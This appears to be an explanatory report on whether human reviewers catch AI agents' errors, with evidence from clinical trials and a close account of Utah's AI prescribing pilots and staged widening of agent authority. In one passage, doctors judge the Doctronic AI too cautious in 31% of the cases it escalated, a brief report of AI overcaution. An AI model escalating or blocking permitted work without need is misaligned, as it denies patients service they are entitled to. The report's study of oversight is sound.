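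The PxDx case, like the nH Predict lawsuit, concerns a doctor signing off on software's recommendations. But to review a claim carefully, a PxDx reviewer would have had to leave the system and look for the patient's record elsewhere.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experiments show that doctors miss errors even when they have more time and no financial pressure. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of the doctors saw the real recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

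The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The group with flawed advice also chose the correct diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 points.

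The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice misled doctors or they only lost the benefit of good advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals partly answers this question. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

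| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of these mammograms. Ten good suggestions had been enough to create that much trust, and an agent in daily use would have a far longer record of good suggestions before its first serious mistake.

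Both experiments had much higher error rates than a good system does. A doctor who notices one bad recommendation in six may begin to doubt the rest, but the claims employee who sees one error in 100 has little reason to. The experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias in routine work. But doctors may also be more careful with real patients than with written cases.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found less cause for concern. Patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist, and the researchers tested whether they could tell from the doctors' notes alone which doctors had received its help. They did hardly better than chance, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the result doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a mistake by the chatbot, and doctors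 who ignored it would have produced the same notes.

In the Pakistani trial and the mammogram experiment, doctors did the work themselves and could use or ignore the advice they were given. The chatbot came closer to an agent, because it did some of the work before the doctor arrived. Reviewing an agent's finished work is probably harder than weighing advice, because the reviewer hasn't worked through the case and may have no opinion of their own to compare with the agent's. The same review that describes the study of 223 professionals reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

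Direct evidence about how well people review agents is scarcer. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its individual requests, but nobody knows how many they should have refused. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's work corrected its invented details but rarely improved its diagnoses.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A reviewer who no longer does the work might also forget how to do it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. This software also only gives advice, but researchers can measure how well doctors perform once it is turned off.

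Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of Polish clinics compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using AI in others (summarized in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed.

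A later prospective trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
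| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Their apparent improvement afterwards almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctors had performed the examinations. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed, though the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%. Also, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial makes a large loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

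Two other sources are more optimistic. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain the result.

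The doctors in all of these studies kept performing colonoscopies. A claims employee who only approves an agent's decisions gets much less practice, and a new employee may never have settled a claim alone. We can't tell from the colonoscopy results what happens to these employees. It would be prudent for reviewers to handle some cases from start to finish without the agent.

### How to make review work better

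Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in June 2026 that having a clinician in the loop doesn't by itself protect patients. They wrote that human oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as real protection, because clinicians lack the time and freedom to question the software's output (quoted in Pakenham-Walsh, *Who's really in the loop?*, 2026). They added that a single reviewer can't see harms that fall mainly on certain groups of patients. Their proposals include making institutions liable and giving communities the power to suspend a harmful system. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II also thinks regulation relies too much on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

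These arguments concern how oversight is organized and don't measure how many errors reviewers miss. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a more practical proposal, under which a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. Cigna's doctors had the authority to reject a recommendation, but they can't have had time to assess each one in 1.2 seconds.

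Training and explanations aren't enough to ensure that reviewers catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and were still misled. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations of how an AI system reached its answer don't reliably reduce automation bias, and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

**Planted errors** are the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. An insurer adds claims with known mistakes to the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. This also helps estimate how many errors the agent makes, which the number of corrections alone doesn't show. If reviewers correct four of the agent's claims in a day but catch only 40% of the planted errors, the agent probably made about ten errors. The method works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, including omissions such as a missing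 blood test, and the insurer must remove the planted claims before any payments go out.

Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare and letting reviewers know at once what they missed. This feedback may also help them learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI has neglected how they learn, and that people who can't learn can't adapt to the AI's strengths and weaknesses. However, the trials with planted errors used them to measure doctors' performance, and none tested whether planting errors regularly improves it.

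Another remedy is to have reviewers **record their own judgment first**, before they see the agent's. This should keep the agent's answer from influencing theirs, but it loses most of the time the agent saved. There is little evidence on how well it works. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again with a model's help. They did both rounds on the same day, and no group saw the model's answer first, so the study can't show whether the order matters. An insurer could use the method on a sample of 50 claims, which would take two and a half hours at three minutes each and would show how often independent judgments differ from the agent's.

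**Workload caps** force an organization to choose between hiring more reviewers and reviewing fewer cases. The argument for them rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 claims a day could instead spend three minutes on 167 of them. Suppose the 1,000 claims contain ten errors, and the quick check catches 30% of the errors it encounters while the slow one catches 90%. The quick check finds three errors. The slow check finds only one or two if the insurer picks the 167 claims at random, but four or five if it can pick claims that contain half of the errors. A cap therefore helps most when the insurer can tell which claims are risky.

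**A second reviewer** helps if the two people miss different errors. Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors will together catch 75% if their misses are unrelated. If both read the same faulty summary, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. The second reviewer may also be tempted to approve a decision because a colleague already has, and van Terheyden's first appeal, to another Cigna doctor, failed.

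The second reviewer can also be another AI model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in a randomized trial with 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which again contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on how accurate three models from different families rated it. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

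This trial is the best evidence for any of these remedies, although it too concerns advice. It can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. The researchers also put the errors in on purpose, so the other models had a good chance of spotting them. Those models might miss a mistake they would have made themselves, and the light would then show green.

Organizations can also measure **override rates**, the share of cases in which reviewers change the agent's decision. These rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since a rate near zero could mean that the agent is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its decisions. This is a problem for any program that treats reviewers' agreement as proof of safety, as Utah's prescription pilot might. Planting errors and measuring the time spent on each case help distinguish between the two explanations. Cigna kept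 monthly scorecards on its doctors, but according to ProPublica they showed how fast each doctor had cleared PxDx cases.

### When review adds errors

If reviewers catch few errors and also spoil some correct decisions, it might be better to do without them. The claims employee shows when this happens. The agent makes ten errors a day and the employee catches half of them, which leaves five. But if the employee also wrongly changes more than five of the 990 correct claims, the insurer ends the day with more errors than it started with. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

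p × d > (1 − p) × s

where p is the agent's error rate, d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and s is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils.

In this example, the reviewer does more harm than good if they spoil more than about one correct claim in 200. If the agent improves until it gets only one claim in 1,000 wrong, that limit becomes one in 2,000. So a useful reviewer can become harmful simply because the agent has improved.

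Research on people and AI working together gives this argument some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A combination can beat people working alone and still lose to the AI, so this finding doesn't mean that AI made people worse. MIT Sloan reports that combinations did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and on creative work.

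In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) argues that such results contradict a basic belief of medical computing, that a person with a computer should do better than either one alone. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the gap on cases like these has probably grown.

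Requiring human review can also do harm. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that clinicians in many poorer countries have enormous numbers of patients, so a rule that assumes someone is always available to review is unrealistic there and may increase the risk.

These findings don't apply directly to agents in a clinic. Someone had already chosen the relevant facts for the written cases, whereas a doctor may know something about a patient that isn't in the record. The doctors in the 2024 trial also used the model as an adviser. Checking an agent's finished claims is a different job, and an employee doing it might make very few of them worse.

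The formula also counts all errors equally. A reviewer who overturns ten correct decisions on $300 claims but stops one mistaken payment of $30,000 has added a net nine errors and saved the insurer $27,000. The case for removing review is convincing only if the agent does better alone when errors are weighted by severity, on the kind of cases it will handle in practice. Even then, separate software should cap the losses, and people should keep checking a sample of the agent's decisions.

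Small food claims could meet these conditions, since a wrong payment costs little and the insurer can check a sample of payments later. Prescription renewals are much less suitable, because a reviewer who rarely improves anything may still be the only person to notice a missing kidney test. Denials of medical treatment don't qualify in places like California, where the law requires a professional to make them.

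Before deciding whether to keep reviewing every claim, an insurer can test whether the reviews help. For each claim that reviewers changed, experts compare the agent's version with the reviewer's without knowing which is which. The insurer also checks a random sample of the unchanged claims for serious errors that reviewers missed. If the experts usually prefer the agent's version and the sample contains few such errors, the insurer has good reason to stop reviewing every claim.

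## How an agent's authority is widened in stages

An insurer that doubts the value of its human reviews can remove them in stages and restore them if errors rise. The table gives the usual order and the evidence that would justify each step.

| Stage | What people do | What justifies the next stage | What should reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests on past cases | Compare the agent's answers with past decisions | Few serious errors, including on rare and difficult cases | A new model or a new type of case |
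| Shadow mode | Decide every case without seeing the agent's answer | Experts rate the agent's decisions at least as highly as the staff's | Errors that the earlier tests missed |
| Approval before action | Accept or reject each proposal | High agreement from reviewers who also catch planted errors | Falling agreement, or a dangerous proposal that reviewers nearly missed |
| Review after action | Check every case once the agent has acted | Few corrections, and none that came too late | One serious error |
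| Spot checks | Check a sample | Nothing further | More errors in the sample, or a serious complaint |

Tests on past cases are inexpensive and put no customer at risk. An insurer can run the agent on 5,000 claims that its staff settled last year and compare the agent's decisions with theirs. But a finished file is easier to assess than a live one. If a claims handler had to ask for a missing receipt, the file now contains it, so the test can't show whether the agent would have asked. An agent can also score well by repeating the staff's mistakes.

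An agent also has to be tested on the task it will be allowed to do. When Doctronic applied to have its AI renew prescriptions in Utah, its main evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or chat. According to the proposal, which the Utah Department of Commerce published with the agreement, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. Treating an urgent-care complaint such as a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether a blood-pressure drug that someone has taken for ten years is still safe.

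In shadow mode, the agent works on real cases but its decisions have no effect. Google's researchers did something similar in Boston when they hid AMIE's management plans from patient and doctor. Staff who can't see the agent's answer can't copy it, so their agreement is better evidence that the agent is right than agreement from a reviewer who may have clicked "approve" without reading.

When the agent and the staff disagree in shadow mode, someone else has to judge whose answer is better. Suppose they differ on 60 of 1,000 claims. Experts who don't know whose answer is whose prefer the staff's on 20 and the agent's on 25, and find both acceptable on the other 15. Not counting mistakes that both made, the agent then made 20 mistakes and the staff 25. Shadow mode saves no staff time, though, and it can't show how customers will react once the agent's decisions take effect. For instance, fraudsters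 will learn which receipts the agent accepts only when it starts paying claims.

The largest step is from approving an agent's actions beforehand to reviewing them afterward, because people can then no longer stop an irreversible error. A clinic might reasonably never take that step for some drugs.

Each increase in an agent's authority should be approved by someone other than the team that built it or a manager with a target for cutting staff. Allianz and Robinhood decide for themselves when to add new kinds of claim or investment. Adding new kinds of cases is separate from loosening oversight of the cases an agent already handles. An insurer that adds travel claims and drops human approval in the same month won't know which change caused any rise in errors.

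### The Doctronic agreement

In Utah, the state must approve each increase in an agent's authority, and it publishes the terms. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for a company that wants to test AI if the agency that regulates the field also signs. The office and the Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and prescription renewals began in December, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

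Doctronic's agent may renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 drugs it may renew excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network with records of filled prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it must send the case to a Utah-licensed doctor. Otherwise, the agent asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent lab tests, then decides whether to renew the prescription.

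The AI system must escalate a case when it falls outside the guidelines, when the information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see a label showing that the renewal came from an AI system, and they can send any renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

The original agreement set out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
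| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires doctors to review every case in phase two and allows sampling only in phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce described the phases the same way in April 2026. However, Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company would check only 10% of cases in phase two.

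Utah now requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must also approve the move, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The signed agreement was less strict and counted 250 patients in total, although Becker's reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

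The new rule is an improvement. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, most of the first renewals could have been for common cholesterol and blood-pressure tablets. Under the old rule, those renewals would also have let the agent renew a heart-rhythm drug that hardly anyone had asked for. The disadvantage is that an uncommon group of drugs may stay in phase one for a long time, but that seems right for drugs on which the agent has little record.

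A more serious gap in the original agreement was that it required Doctronic to measure how often doctors agreed with the AI but set no minimum rate. This is somewhat excusable in a first pilot, because nobody knew how often doctors would agree with each other about renewals. But without a minimum, outsiders can't tell whether the agent has performed well enough to move to phase two or the state has simply decided to allow it.

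Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with separate agreement rates for renewals and refusals. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The agreement included a promise to share the pilot's results with the board, but the members said they first heard of the pilot after the system went live.

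Utah's medical board argued that renewing a prescription is a fresh decision, because a doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the medicine still works, and whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had said at a meeting in March that he feared "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

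The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, writing that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the state could change or cancel the pilot, and that the board was welcome to review the data. It also said the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

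The state's answer was a fair reason to continue phase one, assuming the doctors were reading the cases properly. But it didn't settle the board's main objection, which matters far more in phase two. If every renewal needs a doctor's reassessment, reassessing patients after they have the tablets may be too late. Relations have improved since then, and the board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss pilots.

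### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

The first doctor to review the 72 recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them, or about 66. In the other six or seven cases, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which leaves about two that neither would have approved on the available information.

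The 97% figure deserves less weight than the 91%. The second doctor seems to have reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. A second review of the 66 renewals that the first doctor approved might have failed a few of them.

Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated for clinical reasons. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

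Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91% were based on 100 recommended renewals, its margin of error would be about six percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be about two.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results to advance. They also worked from information the AI had collected, so if it had missed a new kidney problem, they could wrongly agree with a renewal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, announces an independent evaluation, which should help with the conflict of interest. It will help with missing information only if the evaluators can see patients' other records.

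There were no reports of serious harm in roughly the first three months, according to the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with the supervising doctors as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found some weaknesses, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office didn't yet have strong evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for the later phases.

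Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. The state seems to be keeping to its promise that the agent would advance on evidence and not on a timetable. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and continuing beyond it requires a new decision, according to the office's FAQ.

### Records and riskier drugs

After the board's letter, the office considered whether to require that the agent have access to a patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy filled a prescription in March, but not that a blood test in April found failing kidneys. In its memorandum, the office weighed three options: require either access to the record or a free video appointment, encourage patients to accept one of the two, or change nothing.

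The office chose to have Doctronic recommend sharing the record or booking the appointment, and note the reason if a patient declined both. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission.

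The comparison with ordinary care is fair up to a point, but the office itself identified its limit. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The agent has neither advantage, and it renews drugs for long-term illnesses, where past test results matter most.

To defend its choice, the office relied heavily on the drug list, which it said excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list in the original agreement includes metformin, a common diabetes drug, and the memorandum cites kidney results as relevant to metformin. The memorandum also proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, another drug on the list. The exclusions therefore protect patients less than the office suggested.

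For the riskiest drugs on the list, the office proposed keeping doctors involved permanently. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce blood clotting, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last only 30 days. The patient would have to see a doctor at about 90 days, and a doctor would have to review the case twice a year after that.

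Widening authority at different times for different drugs is better than applying one rule to the whole list. A wrong decision about a blood thinner can cause a stroke or a fatal bleed, so there is no reason to move blood thinners to spot checks at the same time as allergy tablets. The office has since removed two drugs from the list altogether: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets.

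### Nolla's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions. Patients pay about $5 a month, answer questions and upload photos of their face. The system scores the acne and can recommend one of eight approved creams and gels, according to Entrepreneur's *Utah's Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions*.

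Nolla's agent makes a broader decision than Doctronic's, since it diagnoses a condition and starts treatment. But its mistakes will usually do less damage, because the pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes oral drugs and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. An agent can justifiably have more freedom on one task than on another that looks simpler if its mistakes would do less harm.

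Nolla reports testing its AI system for prescribing acne treatments on more than 10,000 cases before launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in the company's internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, have agreements to renew prescriptions. Legion's covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, and its terms appear in a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce.

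| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams or gels |
| Doctors approve before action | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | More than 98% | At least 95% |
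| Doctors review after action | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Spot checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the second stage would cover about 500 more patients, but other reports give 400 more, for a total of 500. The size of the first stage is also in some doubt, because press reports put it at 100 patients, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says such a pilot must show 95% agreement across "hundreds of cases" before it can apply to advance.

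Two independent doctors must approve each of Nolla's first-stage prescriptions, which is much stricter than counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepts it. If each doctor approved 91% of prescriptions and their doubts were unrelated, 83% of prescriptions would get both approvals and 99% would get at least one. In practice, doctors tend to doubt the same difficult cases, so the gap would be smaller. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many doctors reviewed each case and what counted as agreement.

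Nolla must also not miss any "hard stops", conditions in which the software has to halt and hand the case to a person. This requirement matters because the 95% threshold alone would allow five wrong prescriptions in 100, however dangerous they were. Choosing the wrong gel would count as one of those five, but a single prescription to a pregnant patient would be enough to keep Nolla from advancing.

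Legion's agent must stop if a patient has suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or severe side effects, or is pregnant. It meets its thresholds only if doctors disagree with no more than four of its first 250 decisions and no more than nine of the next 1,000.

Such high thresholds can encourage lenient review. According to the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If doctors agree with one another only about 91% of the time, even an excellent agent couldn't reach 98% on the same cases unless its reviewers approved doubtful decisions. Legion's shorter list of drugs may produce fewer disagreements, but a company that needs its reviewers' approval to expand still has little reason to employ strict ones. Planting errors to test the reviewers, or having independent doctors decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's decisions, would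 help the state guard against this.

### How an agent loses authority

Taking authority away from an agent should be much easier than granting it. An agent needs to handle hundreds of cases well to justify moving to the next stage, because even 250 without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of about 1%. One serious injury can be enough reason to return it to an earlier stage, at least until somebody has found the cause.

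Utah applies this rule to pilots like Nolla's. The company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate pause, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. The pause takes effect even if Nolla disputes that the AI was at fault, so the agent doesn't keep prescribing during a long argument.

Such a rule depends on somebody noticing the harm, and a slow injury may never prompt a report. Spot checks are meant to catch what goes unreported, but they can easily miss rare errors. Suppose an agent in the final stage renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and begins to get one in 200 wrong. If doctors check a random 5% of them, they will read 100 files, and there is about a 60% chance that none will contain an error. Checking 10% would cut that chance to about 37%. A clinic could make the same number of reviews more useful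 by focusing on older patients and riskier drugs.

Reviewers should also go back to checking everything when the agent changes. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have judged some of its escalations too cautious. That might help patients, but the 91% agreement rate applies to the current version. A less cautious version would approve some renewals that the current one escalates, and doctors may agree with far fewer of those approvals.

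TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company gets a system approved and then changes it substantially with much less scrutiny. Utah's agreements protect against the most obvious kind. Nolla would like to treat patients from the age of 13 and is considering offering birth control. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's agreement with Nolla, bars the company from providing services outside its proposal and requires every party to sign any amendment to that proposal.

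A new version of the model is harder to police because the task stays the same on paper. The review phases in Doctronic's agreement are based on the number of patients, not the software version, so an agent could pass phase one with one model and reach spot checks with another. A safer rule would treat a substantial update as a new agent. The clinic could run the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one for a few hundred cases and have doctors judge the differences without knowing which version produced which answer. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already keep an old model running beside its replacement, so this shouldn't be too difficult.

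## The comparison with new staff, and what a good record proves

Hospitals, insurers and trading firms have long given new doctors, claims adjusters and traders little authority at first, and more as supervisors see good work. Many advisers now tell companies to treat AI agents the same way. Whether that makes sense depends on how much a good record can prove, and on whether it proves the same thing about software as about a person.

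### How people earn authority

Medical educators often divide a trainee's work into "entrustable professional activities", an idea the Dutch researcher Olle ten Cate proposed in 2005. Each is a task, such as managing patients with cataracts, that a supervisor can hand over completely once the trainee has shown the necessary competence. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) describes five levels of supervision. At level 1 the trainee only watches. The trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room at level 2, with one close by at level 3, and unsupervised at level 4. At level 5 the trainee can supervise others.

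Trainees hold a separate level for each task. In one example, a trainee reaches level 4 for one task in the second year and for another only at the end of the fourth year. Trust can also lapse, so Ten Cate and Taylor want each task's description to include how long the trust lasts if the doctor stops practising the task. An obstetrics resident who handles complex births alone at a general hospital may need supervision again after moving to a specialist hospital, where the patients are much sicker.

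Supervisors judge trainees on more than results. *Entrustment as Assessment* (Ten Cate, 2016) lists ability, integrity, reliability and humility as qualities to consider. Humility includes knowing when to ask for help. A supervisor might ask the trainee, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?"

These decisions can rest on little evidence. At Utrecht's medical school, students can move to indirect supervision on most smaller tasks after two good discussions and two brief observations. A common rule lets trainees perform colonoscopies independently after 140 supervised ones, but in one study all the trainees reached a 90% success rate only after 500. Ten Cate and Taylor warn that struggling trainees tend to advance by default because nobody has enough evidence to hold them back. An agent project could easily advance for the same reason.

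Insurers mostly rely on money limits. According to the law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, a new adjuster may be allowed to pay only a few thousand dollars on a claim, and a more experienced one $20,000 to $50,000. Claims software often enforces these limits, so insurers set hard limits for people before they set them for agents. A form that California Courts (2023) use for workers' compensation has three levels of settlement authority. The outside claims firm can settle for up to $10,000 and a member of the courts' program for up to $100,000, while anything larger needs approval from four committee members and an administrator.

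A limit per claim doesn't restrict the total paid across claims. In a letter about one employer's adjusters, the U.S. Department of Labor (2002) noted that even an adjuster with minimal authority could commit as much as $8 million of the company's money in a year. An agent can settle claims much faster than an adjuster, so it needs a daily limit too.

On trading desks, FMSB's *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), a draft industry standard, describes limits for the firm, the business, the desk and the individual. In O'Reilly's *Trading Risk*, a risk manager describes setting one position size that a trader can hold alone, another that needs the risk manager's approval, and a third that needs the desk head's. He also investigates traders who stay far below their limits, because a seat on the desk is valuable. An agent that escalates nearly everything deserves the same scrutiny. KPMG (2021)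 recommends that trading mandates distinguish junior from senior traders and that control staff recertify the mandates periodically.

Mandates also include daily or weekly loss limits, according to CertFuel's *Trader Mandates and Aggregation Units*, a study guide for brokerage exams. Suppose a junior trader may hold $2 million of shares and lose up to $20,000 a day. If the trader holds the full amount and the shares fall 1%, the trader has to stop for the day, whether the cause was a bad decision or bad luck. Loss limits would suit agents well, because nobody has to work out what went wrong before the trading stops.

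### Advice to manage agents like staff

In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) argues that companies should treat agents less like new technology and more like employees. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise's New Hire Is an AI Agent* summarizes the advice as giving each agent a human supervisor, regular reviews, and a job description that states where its authority stops and when it must ask a person. Each agent should also be treated as an intern until it has proved itself in real work, according to the same summary.

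*To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, 2026) calls for a new kind of manager for AI agents. Workday's *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake* recommends onboarding agents as rigorously as people, though Workday sells software for managing staff and so has an interest in the comparison.

Some teams already work this way. An employee interviewed for *Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’* (2026) described giving an agent low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chats, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Another interviewee compared this to giving a junior employee easy tasks first.

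Two proposed software designs resemble entrustable activities, since good work on one task does not earn an agent authority on another. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent is promoted separately for each skill. Each promotion requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, but the system demotes the agent automatically if quality falls. Under *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent could assess potential customers on its own while its contract negotiations stayed in shadow mode.

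However, calling an agent an employee may weaken oversight. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that when AI was presented as an employee, managers caught 18% fewer errors in its work and individual accountability for errors fell by nine percentage points.

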